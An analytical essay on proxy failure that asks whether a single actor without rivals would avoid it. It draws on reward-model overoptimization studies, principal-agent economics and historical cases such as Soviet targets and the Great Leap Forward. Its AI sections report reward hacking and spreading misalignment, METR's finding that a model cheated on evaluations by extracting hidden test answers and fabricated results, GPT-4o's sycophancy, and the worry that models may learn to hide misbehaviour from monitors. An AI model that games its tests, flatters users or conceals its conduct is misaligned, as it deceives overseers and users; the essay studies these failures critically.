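Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their person can do better than Midas if she or her machine has certain abilities. One remedy is a machine that raises the proxy while holding every unmeasured attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. But the machine must avoid affecting a large number of things that nobody has listed for it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this fundamentally difficult. Such a machine can also achieve very little when resources are fully in use. In the police example, holding unmeasured work at 80 keeps measured work at 20.

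Another remedy lets the person watch what happens, revise the proxy regularly and switch the machine off. But a sufficiently wasteful machine could destroy something unmeasured for a tiny gain in the proxy, so a person who wanted to be safe in the worst case would have to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the machine never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from one attribute it uses for another. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, and small improvements in the proxy will also improve true value. In the police example, she would reward measured work until $m = 50$ and then stop. This works only if she knows the sensitivities and the machine doesn't change the world faster than she can react. A single actor might have an advantage here, since no rivals would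 be hurrying it.

She can reach the best possible state by combining these approaches. At each interval, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine keeps all the others unchanged. The combination needs everything that each approach needs separately.

Neth points out that an operator who could measure every attribute, and how much each matters in every state, would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a less demanding rule of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things start getting worse. The operator then has to know only whether true value is rising or falling, although that can be hard to tell when the effects take years to appear. All of the remedies require the operator to know things about its own values and its own machine, not to defeat or persuade a rival, and removing competition does not supply that knowledge.

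### Overoptimization in the laboratory

Experiments on language models show how far developers can push a proxy before the real goal suffers. Companies commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study, measured what happens when this training goes on too long.

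Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the public and called its scores the gold reward. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of these judgements. They then optimized chatbots against the small models and checked the results against the large one. In one method, best-of-$n$, a chatbot writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. The gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ the gold reward followed

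$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold reward is therefore highest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues had chosen this formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still made good predictions when they raised $n$ to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

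Larger reward models and more data made the peak higher. A larger chatbot reached its peak at almost the same distance and overoptimized about as much, although one might expect a more capable system to exploit a proxy faster. Each run involved one chatbot and one reward model in a single laboratory, and competition played no part in the result. The main weakness of the evidence is that an AI model stood in for the public. The experiment tested a small proxy that imitated a larger one, and the gap between the larger one and real people may behave differently.

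The same pattern appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons in the data and $K$ is how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and risks making the answers worse. In experiments with a much larger gold model than the one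 in 2022, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Merging rival companies into a single actor would pool their data, but the logarithm limits how much this would help. If ten companies with a million comparisons each became one, $\log M$ would rise from about 13.8 to 16.1, and the largest achievable gain would rise by only about 8%, leaving aside the constants in the formula. The data would also still come from the same kind of judgement. In this model the labels reflect the true reward, sometimes with noise, but real raters also overlook things and cannot see effects that take years.

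The same authors summarize a related result about how likely a catastrophe is, a question *Fragility of Value* leaves open. By their account, in the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an agent that optimizes an objective about outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability when the range of possible outcomes is large. This is stronger than showing that a catastrophic target exists, though it is still a theorem about a simplified world.

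### Cheating on tests

AI developers often train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the program working. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing the task, for example by finding out what the tests check and producing only that.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides evidence that the damage can spread beyond the task. In its training runs, misaligned behaviour in general rose only when the model learned to reward hack, and at about the point where it did so. Prompts that described hacking as acceptable in that setting kept the misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never hacked. Training a model on invented documents to give it the same belief worked less well. The model expressed the belief even under hostile questioning but still developed the wider misalignment.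 A flawed score can therefore damage more than the thing it was supposed to measure, even within a single training run with no competitor involved. The link between hacking and wider misbehaviour is a correlation across runs, but the effect of the prompts is some evidence that hacking helps to cause it.

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, found in June that cheating had made a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to measure. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it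 extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The trade publication R&D World reports that OpenAI, in its safety documentation for the model, also acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

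GPT-5.6 Sol was working alone on scored tests when it cheated, so rivals played no part in what it did. METR did not determine why it cheated, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Competition might explain why OpenAI released the model when it did, but a sole developer grading its models with imperfect tests would also have to decide what counts as success. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

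METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected incidents is a proxy for good behaviour, so a developer that trained its models to reduce that number might teach them to hide misbehaviour better.

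### Pleasing users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

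Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, its automated tests gave satisfactory results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision. Its first explanation, reproduced on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Christiano's example of Bob the voter has the same structure.

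OpenAI's account mentions no competitor, only a company, its users and a rating that left out part of what both wanted. Rivals could still have had an influence, because a company that fears losing users has an extra reason to value what they like today and may be in more of a hurry to release updates. But a monopoly that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would have received the same ratings from the same users and seen the same good test results.

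## How one actor fails when it must measure its own subordinates

The state formed from the fifty merged cities needs police officers, who answer to commanders, who report to headquarters. Headquarters cannot watch them all, and having no rivals does not help it see what an officer does three hundred miles away. It judges and rewards its people by what they can count and report. Economists call whoever delegates work the principal and whoever does it the agent. The principal's difficulty is that the agent knows more about the work.

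### Two tasks and one measure

Most early models of this relationship gave the agent a single task. In those models, paying more for measured output brings more output, and the main reason to limit this pay is that output depends partly on luck, which is a risk agents dislike. They could not explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the agent has several tasks. Incentive pay then makes agents work harder but also shifts their attention from one task to another.

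In their model the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$. The effort costs him $C(t)$ and brings the principal an expected benefit $B(t)$. She sees only measurements that contain random error, and some tasks may have no measurement at all. She pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each measurement. The best contract maximizes

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

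where $\alpha$ is the list of commission rates, $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk and $\Sigma$ describes the errors. The last term is the cost of making his pay depend on luck. The principal sets the rates, but the agent then picks whatever efforts suit him best. The fixed sum does not appear because it only divides the gains between them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant. In their model, people will do some work without a bonus and need incentives only to do more.

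Suppose a police officer willingly works 10 hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them. He can solve recorded crimes, which headquarters counts, or get to know residents, which it does not. Each task is useless without the other, so the value of his day is the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. His commander asks for five hours on each, and the value is 25. Headquarters then offers a commission for each solved crime. The officer now works 12 hours, all on solving crimes, and the value of his day falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

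A tiny commission would have done the same damage. It might have brought only a few extra minutes of work, but he would still have spent no time with residents, because an hour with them would pay nothing and an hour on crimes would pay something. If headquarters fined him for each solved crime, he would abandon that task instead, and the value would again be zero. Headquarters therefore does best to pay no commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder repairing a house, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. Their result holds even if the builder does not mind risk.

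The collapse is so abrupt because the officer finds the two tasks equally tiring and has no preference between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a milder case, a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

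$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. The fraction is the effort the teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit she puts into basic skills. It comes from the second derivatives of her cost function.

When $B_1$ is 10 and $B_2$ is 12, and each extra hour spent teaching basic skills takes half an hour from teaching thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If it takes a whole hour, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, so the school should pay teachers less when test scores rise. But if teaching basic skills makes thinking easier to teach, and each extra hour on basic skills adds a quarter of an hour of teaching thinking, the best bonus is 10 + 3 = 13. How strongly to reward a proxy therefore depends on how the rewarded work affects the unmeasured work. A better test of basic skills would not solve the problem, because the formula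 already assumes the test is perfect.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept what remained, but managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. A franchisee will look after the restaurant because they own its future value, while an employed manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. Other explanations are possible, since people who choose to buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

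The principal in this model avoids proxy failure because she knows that the unmeasured task matters. She keeps the incentive weak and accepts a day worth 25 instead of pushing for 12 hours of work. A real principal might not know that the unmeasured task matters, or might want more effort than people will give freely. Fixed pay also works only if the agent will do some work without a bonus. If the officer were willing to work zero hours instead of ten, a fixed wage would leave the value of his day at zero.

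When tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the ones that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A school could hire one teacher for basic skills and another for thinking. A police force would find its work harder to divide, because the officer who investigates a burglary is often the one residents learn to trust or distrust.

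### Soviet targets

The Soviet government owned the factories and planned their output, so a badly run factory had little to fear from bankruptcy. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners counted output in tons. The best-known story about Soviet targets is less well documented and probably untrue. In it, planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get millions of flimsy ones, then reward it for weight and get a single enormous nail. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) repeats the story but calls it apocryphal.

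A more general problem was the ratchet effect. The economist Joseph Berliner, drawing on interviews with Soviet émigrés, described managers who avoided doing too well because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Suppose a factory with a target of 100 tons could make 120. If the manager makes 120, he earns a bonus this year but gets a target of 120 next year, when one late delivery of steel could cost him the bonus. If he makes 102, he earns nearly as much and hides his spare capacity. The planners then believe that the factory can make only about 102 tons.

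The manager in this example has no rival inside or outside the country. He is protecting himself from next year's target, so the effect would occur even in a country with a single factory. It requires only a principal who learns from results and cannot promise to ignore what she learns. A monopoly or a world government would also want to learn from results.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

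In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrial growth. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16 and 30 million people. Historians and economists have proposed several causes, including collective farms, which gave peasants less reason to work, and the state's seizure of too much grain. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) adds that the central government acted on false harvest figures from its own officials.

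In June 1958, village officials in Henan province claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others soon claimed more, and by late September the record was about 64 tonnes. The claimed record for rice rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in early September. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that exaggerated their total grain output that year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4%, while Sichuan reported double its actual output and Shandong over-reported by 307.8%.

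The leadership knew that the reports were inflated and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture, gave Mao a harvest estimate of 425 million tons, which he had already reduced to allow for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. Later calculations put the harvest at 200 million. A superior who knows that a proxy is biased can still be badly misled if she does not know by how much.

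The government believed China had more grain than it could use, so it planted less. The area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output dropped by 15% in 1959, but the state took more grain from the countryside than the year before and exported 4.16 million tons, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

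Fan and colleagues inferred what the central government knew about the famine from how each level of government handled grain. The centre decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. Using provincial records from 1954 to 1966, the researchers found that officials were selling back more grain in the worst-hit provinces by 1959 at the latest. The centre did not adjust its transfers to the severity of the famine until 1961. This suggests that the provinces knew about the famine roughly two years before the centre responded.

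The evidence could also mean that Mao knew of the deaths and accepted them for the sake of industrial growth, in which case the cause was his aims and not a false figure. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely because the peasants were his political base, the famine damaged his standing in the party, and he reversed most of his policies once the famine was widely known. None of these arguments is conclusive, since a ruler may also reverse a policy because it has become too damaging to him.

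The prospect of promotion may have pushed officials further, but the figures below are not safe to rely on. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces under full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces under alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternate members took about 3% more excess grain, and that this went with about 1.11 extra deaths per thousand people. The editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the paper, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable.

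Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, instead compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been alike in most other ways. The difference in grain procurement near the line was three times the average difference between full and alternate members. This supports the career explanation, but Kung is one of the two scholars whose earlier findings are in doubt. The case for false reporting does not depend on either article.

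### English hospitals and American schools

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a gentler example. From 2001 to 2005 the government published an annual rating for each NHS trust, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services. Each trust received between zero and three stars, a process Bevan and Hood call naming and shaming in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). Trusts had strong reasons to meet a small number of key targets, some of them limits on waiting times. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood describe the system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it to Soviet rule. They argue that it relied on letting a part of health care stand for the whole.

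The targets seem to have worked for what they measured. English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily", according to Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer whom Bevan's own university, LSE, quotes with approval. The rest of the United Kingdom is a useful comparison because the four national health services were very similar except in how governments ran them, as REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study of Bevan's research, describes.

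Bevan and Hood also found gaming. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, they concluded that management by targets always creates gaming, in which staff and managers try to hit the targets even if overall quality falls. That is a strong claim to base on one health service. A hospital can, for example, meet a limit on waiting in its emergency department by keeping patients outside in ambulances until a doctor is free. The gaming shows that meeting the targets did not always mean better care, but it does not show that patients were worse off overall, since some benefited from shorter waits for surgery.

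In schools, the gaming has included plain cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom officials caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's public schools for classes with unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns in their answer sheets. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Most classrooms showed no sign of cheating. But their method could not detect teachers who honestly taught the tested material and neglected everything else, which is the distortion Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

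### How much rivalry the cases contain

The real organizations in these cases all had some rivals. The multitask model is a cleaner test because it has only one principal and one agent.

| Case | Rivals outside | Rivalry among subordinates | Pressure that needs no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories | Foreign powers | Managers could compete for promotion and scarce materials | A good year raised the next year's target |
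| Great Leap Forward | Britain, which Mao had vowed to overtake | Localities raced to report record yields | Officials feared punishment for doubting the campaign |
| English hospitals | No rival health service, but parties competed to run the government | Published stars invited comparison between trusts | Missing a key target could cost a trust its rating |
| Multitask model | None | None | The commission itself |

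The Great Leap Forward is the case with the most rivalry. In 1957 Mao had promised that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years, in answer to a Soviet boast about overtaking the United States. He also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with each other. Harvest claims kept rising because each new record had to beat the last, and they would probably have been smaller without that competition.

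Even without other provinces to compete with, officials would have had a reason to lie, because they had to please Mao. He removed the leader of Henan for being too cautious, and in 1959 he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticized the inflated figures. Fan and colleagues connect their findings to an economic model by Prendergast (1993), in which a worker tells his supervisor what she already believes because her opinion of him decides his pay. The model works with only one worker. Its supervisor is more rational than Mao seems to have been, because she allows for the flattery, so it does not consistently bias her decisions.

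A single actor also has some choice over whether its subordinates compete. A principal who cannot tell whether a harvest was good can compare it with the neighbours' harvests and reward the best, so she does not have to set a fixed standard. Mao could have stopped this competition without defeating anyone, and so could a sole AI developer whose teams compete for computing power. Either would have less information without it, though after the summer of 1958 the comparisons gave Mao very little.

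Internal rivalry therefore seems to be a contributing cause. It made the false reports larger, but the ratchet effect and the case of the officer with his commission can both arise without it. Apart from the model, these cases show proxy failure in organizations with weak or distant outside rivals, so they cannot show how large the failure would have been with no rivals anywhere.

### A general theory of proxy failure

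John and colleagues argue that examples like these have a common mechanism, in which a regulator rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for its goal. In their opening example, the French government of Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying residents for each rat's tail. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

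They give three reasons why a regulator can hardly avoid proxies. First, it cannot observe most goals directly, a limit they call legibility, after James Scott's use of the word in his work on state planning. Second, it cannot foresee every consequence of what the agents do. Third, it has to rank its options to choose between them, which pushes it towards a single number. None of these limits comes from having competitors, so a world government would face them too.

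Pressure towards proxy failure arises if feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the situation is complicated enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. John and colleagues think that more complicated systems offer more of these ways, although they say that nobody has rigorously tested this. They also say that the pressure may not lead to failure, for example because the proxy is so closely tied to the goal that it is hard to fake, or because people care about the goal for its own sake.

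Agents can undermine a measure without intending to. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. Speed is the mother's proxy for health. A weak newborn with unusually strong forelimbs can beat a healthier one, so natural selection favours strong forelimbs, although no newborn plans to deceive its mother. John and colleagues conclude that selection can have the same effect as incentives.

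John and colleagues think that competition limits proxy failure inside a firm, because a firm whose internal measures go too far wrong will lose money and may go bankrupt. A planned economy lacks this limit, so they expect proxy failure to matter even more there. More generally, they expect it to be persistent and far-reaching when the regulator faces few constraints. On this view, removing a single actor's rivals would remove a safeguard against proxy failure.

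The safeguard protects the firm's profit, which is itself a proxy for what customers and everyone else need. A company can go bankrupt because its sales bonuses ruin its products, but not because its factories warm the climate, unless a government makes it pay for the damage. Oliver Braganza, one of the four, makes a similar point in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He thinks markets discipline managers, but whole economies may still suffer proxy failure. His suggestions include combining several proxies so that each covers something the others miss. He also warns that measuring everything takes time and money that an organization needs for its real work, and describes the alternative as less competition, fewer measures and more reliance on people's own motivation to do their jobs well.

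The theory's breadth is also a weakness. John and colleagues treat markets, peahens and the brain's dopamine system as regulators with goals, although a peahen need not have any goal in mind. Their examples show that the same pattern can appear in all of these places, but not how often it does, because the paper collects reported failures and does not count the proxies that work.

### When the subordinates are AI systems

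If a single actor replaced its ambitious officials with copies of one AI model, the copies would have no careers to advance, and headquarters could record everything they did. But they might still compete if each had its own goal. Suppose fifty copies run the fifty cities, each aims to lower reported crime in its own city, and all draw officers from the same reserve. Each copy has a reason to demand officers whom another city needs more. The fish farm owners in Alexander's story were identical too, with the same costs and earnings, and they still ruined the lake.

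Copies with a single shared goal would have no such reason to compete. But if that goal were to lower reported crime across the whole state, they would cooperate to lower the reported figures. No copy would gain anything by exposing another's false figures, whereas a rival official might expose a colleague's to win promotion.

Identical subordinates would also tend to make the same mistakes. In 1958 the gap between Jilin's exaggeration and Shandong's could have alerted a careful reader that the reports were unreliable. Fifty copies in similar cities might all understate crime by the same proportion, and comparing their reports would not reveal it. But checking them would take less work. If an honest survey of one city found twice as much crime as its copy had reported, headquarters could double the other forty-nine figures, as long as the copy had not known which city the surveyors would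 visit.

Complete records weaken the first of John and colleagues' three limits, because headquarters could then see what its subordinates did. But nobody could read the records of fifty cities, so another AI system would have to read and score them, and its score would also be a proxy.

Training creates something that looks like competition even when there is only one AI system, because it strengthens whatever scores well. John and colleagues include such cases in their theory, treating the possible strategies as the agents and the AI's design as the regulator. The strategies compete for selection roughly as newborn marsupials compete for teats. But a discarded strategy has no money, power or position to lose. If this counted as competition, all optimization would be competitive, and nobody could remove competition without giving up optimization. Removing the developer's rivals would not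 change this kind of selection.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy also changes when the agent is a machine. They advise paying a fixed wage to the officer who willingly works ten hours and asking him to divide his time sensibly. A developer can't start there, because an untrained model has no willingness to serve anyone, and the developer has to create it by training on some measurable signal. The nearest equivalent of a weak incentive is to train less hard on the proxy and stop before true performance starts to fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer with an intent-aligned system could treat it like the salaried officer, asking for five hours on each task and offering no reward for the count. Until it had such a system, a sole developer would face the same problem as one with competitors.

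## What competition adds to the failure

Competition starts to matter when somebody finds a better but more expensive way to measure what people want. A sole developer can choose to pay for it, but a company with rivals may go out of business if it does.

### The alignment tax in numbers

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from chatbot subscriptions. It trains the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, which sometimes favour flattery, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o. Its researchers then develop a better signal. They contact a sample of users three months after a conversation, ask whether the advice turned out well, and train the chatbot on the replies. The interviews cost $5 million a year, so the alignment tax is 5% of revenue.

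If the company's other costs are $70 million, it makes $30 million a year, a margin of 30%, and would still make $25 million after paying for the interviews. If its other costs are $98 million, it makes only $2 million, and the interviews would turn that into a loss of $3 million a year, which it could cover only until its savings ran out.

Competition tends to keep margins thin because rivals can undercut a company that charges far more than its costs. The company with the 2% margin could raise its price by 5%. If every subscriber stayed, revenue would rise to $105 million and profit would return to $2 million. But users can't tell good advice from flattery on the day they receive it, and a rival offers what looks like the same product for less. If a tenth of the subscribers left and costs did not fall, the company would take in $94.5 million and spend $103 million.

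The tax ruins a company only if its competitors don't pay it too. If a law made every chatbot company carry out the interviews, they could all raise their prices by 5%, and no subscriber could save money by switching. Likewise, Alexander's fish farmers could afford their filters if they all ran one. A monopoly doesn't face this problem because it has no competitors to undercut it.

Removing competition makes the better system affordable but gives the actor no reason to buy it, so the actor may still decide not to. The owners of a monopoly with a 30% margin might prefer to keep the $5 million, and subscribers with no other chatbot to use can do little about it. A world government might also prefer to spend the money on something else.

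The margin doesn't matter if no better method exists at any price. Suppose the effects of a chatbot's advice took twenty years to appear and users could not judge them even then. Every company, however rich, would keep training its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, and so would a sole developer.

| Better method | Single actor | Competing companies with thin margins |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | Damage occurs | Damage occurs |
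| Exists and costs more | Damage occurs unless the actor chooses to pay | Damage occurs unless a rule makes everyone pay |
| Exists and costs nothing extra | No need for damage, though the actor may be slow to change | No need for damage, and customers may speed up the change |

Competition therefore matters most when a better system exists but costs more. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of the values at stake, so much of the damage belongs in the top row. If alignment research succeeds, more of the damage will move to the middle row, and competition will matter more.

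A company or country that can bear the tax may still lose influence if the tax slows its growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. Reckless actors may outgrow careful ones, which shifts power towards the reckless even if nobody changes their mind. Careful actors may also lower their standards to keep up.

The size of the effect depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose caution slows a country's growth by a fifth. If its reckless neighbour grows by 3% a year, the cautious country grows by 2.4%, and after ten years the neighbour's relative size has increased by only 6%. If AI lets the neighbour grow by 50% a year and the cautious country by 40%, the neighbour's relative size has roughly doubled in the same ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than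 a decade, so its concern about small differences in caution is reasonable if that forecast is right. A world government that chose the slower rate would end up with less wealth, but no neighbour would overtake it.

### Competing for talented staff

Competition can also distort how an organization pays its workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, has only one employer. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) extends the idea to workers who differ in talent and who alone know how talented they are. It compares a single employer with many employers who compete to hire them.

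Every contract pays a fixed salary plus a bonus on measured output, such as individual sales. Talented workers produce more measured output for the same effort. The employer knows how much the unmeasured task is worth, so no distortion comes from the employer misunderstanding its own goals.

The fifty cities can illustrate the results, using numbers chosen to fit the model's equations. One police officer in three is talented. Each unit of effort is worth 12 to the city, whether an officer spends it solving crimes, which the city counts, or getting to know residents, which it does not. Officers get 6 units of satisfaction from each unit of effort with residents. Spending $a$ units of effort on residents and $b$ on crimes costs an officer $a^2/2 + b^2/2 + ab/2$, so each kind of work makes the other more tiring. For the same effort, a talented officer solves 2 units more crime than an ordinary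 one.

The ideal bonus rate is 6, which leads officers to divide their effort equally. A city that could tell which officers were talented would pay everyone that rate. When cities cannot tell, the outcome depends on how many of them are hiring.

| Who hires | Officer | Bonus rate | Effort with residents | Effort on crimes | Joint benefit of the effort to officer and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
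| One merged state | Ordinary | 5.25 | 4.5 | 3 | 95.6 |
| One merged state | Talented | 6 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
| Competing cities | Ordinary | 6 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
| Competing cities | Talented | 9 | 2 | 8 | 90 |

The merged state wants to pay talented officers no more than it must. But a talented officer can always take the contract meant for ordinary officers and earn more on it than they do, because he solves more crimes. The larger the bonus in that contract, the more the state must pay him to turn it down. The state therefore trims the ordinary officers' bonus to save money on the talented ones. As a result, ordinary officers do slightly less measured work and slightly more unmeasured work than is ideal.

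Competition creates a different problem, because cities raise their bonus rates to attract talented officers. A high fixed salary would attract everyone, while a high bonus rate attracts mainly those who expect to solve many crimes. Each city therefore shifts its pay towards the bonus until ordinary officers no longer want the contract, which happens at a rate of 9 in the example. Talented officers then do twice the ideal amount of work on crimes and half the ideal amount with residents. A city that went back to a rate of 6 would lose them to its neighbours.

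The average loss per officer is 0.25 with one employer and 2 with competing employers. Other numbers could reverse the order. With this kind of effort cost, competition is worse than a single employer if

$$\frac{q_H}{2q_L} + \sqrt{\frac{q_H}{q_L}} < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{A}{\Delta\theta}$$

where $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the shares of talented and ordinary workers, $A$ is the value of the unmeasured task, $\Delta\theta$ is the gap in talent, and $\gamma$ is how much each task adds to the strain of the other. In the example the left side is about 0.96 and the right side is 4. If the unmeasured task were worthless, the right side would be zero and competition would be better. The more the unmeasured work matters, the stronger the case against competition.

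Bénabou and Tirole also varied how easily workers can choose one employer over another. As choosing becomes easier, the single employer's distortion shrinks, disappears, and then gives way to the opposite distortion. Total welfare is therefore highest at a moderate level of competition. As competition increases, neither talented nor ordinary workers become worse off, but the gap between them grows and profits fall.

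In the simplest version of the model, a regulator could cap bonuses at the ideal rate and restore the best outcome without merging the employers. But if employers can get round the cap by attracting talented people with perks, such as looser terms for quitting, the cap may make things worse.

The main evidence comes from finance, and it is only suggestive. Bénabou and Tirole quote an account by Desai in which investment banks lost their best people to hedge funds that paid more, then copied the funds' pay and risk-taking. Between 1998 and 2006, the share of the major banks' revenue from trading for themselves rose from below 20% to 45%, though they may have had other reasons to trade more in those years.

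This kind of pressure depends on workers who can leave and who know something about themselves that the employer does not. Replacing the officers with AI would remove this pressure, because a company does not have to attract copies of its own AI model, though it would still have to attract customers.

### Lenient emissions tests

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to do them. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. The fee is small compared with what a station can earn from a loyal customer's repairs. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

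*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and checked whether stations with more rivals passed more cars. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, enough to let through one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times this effect. The result held after the study controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

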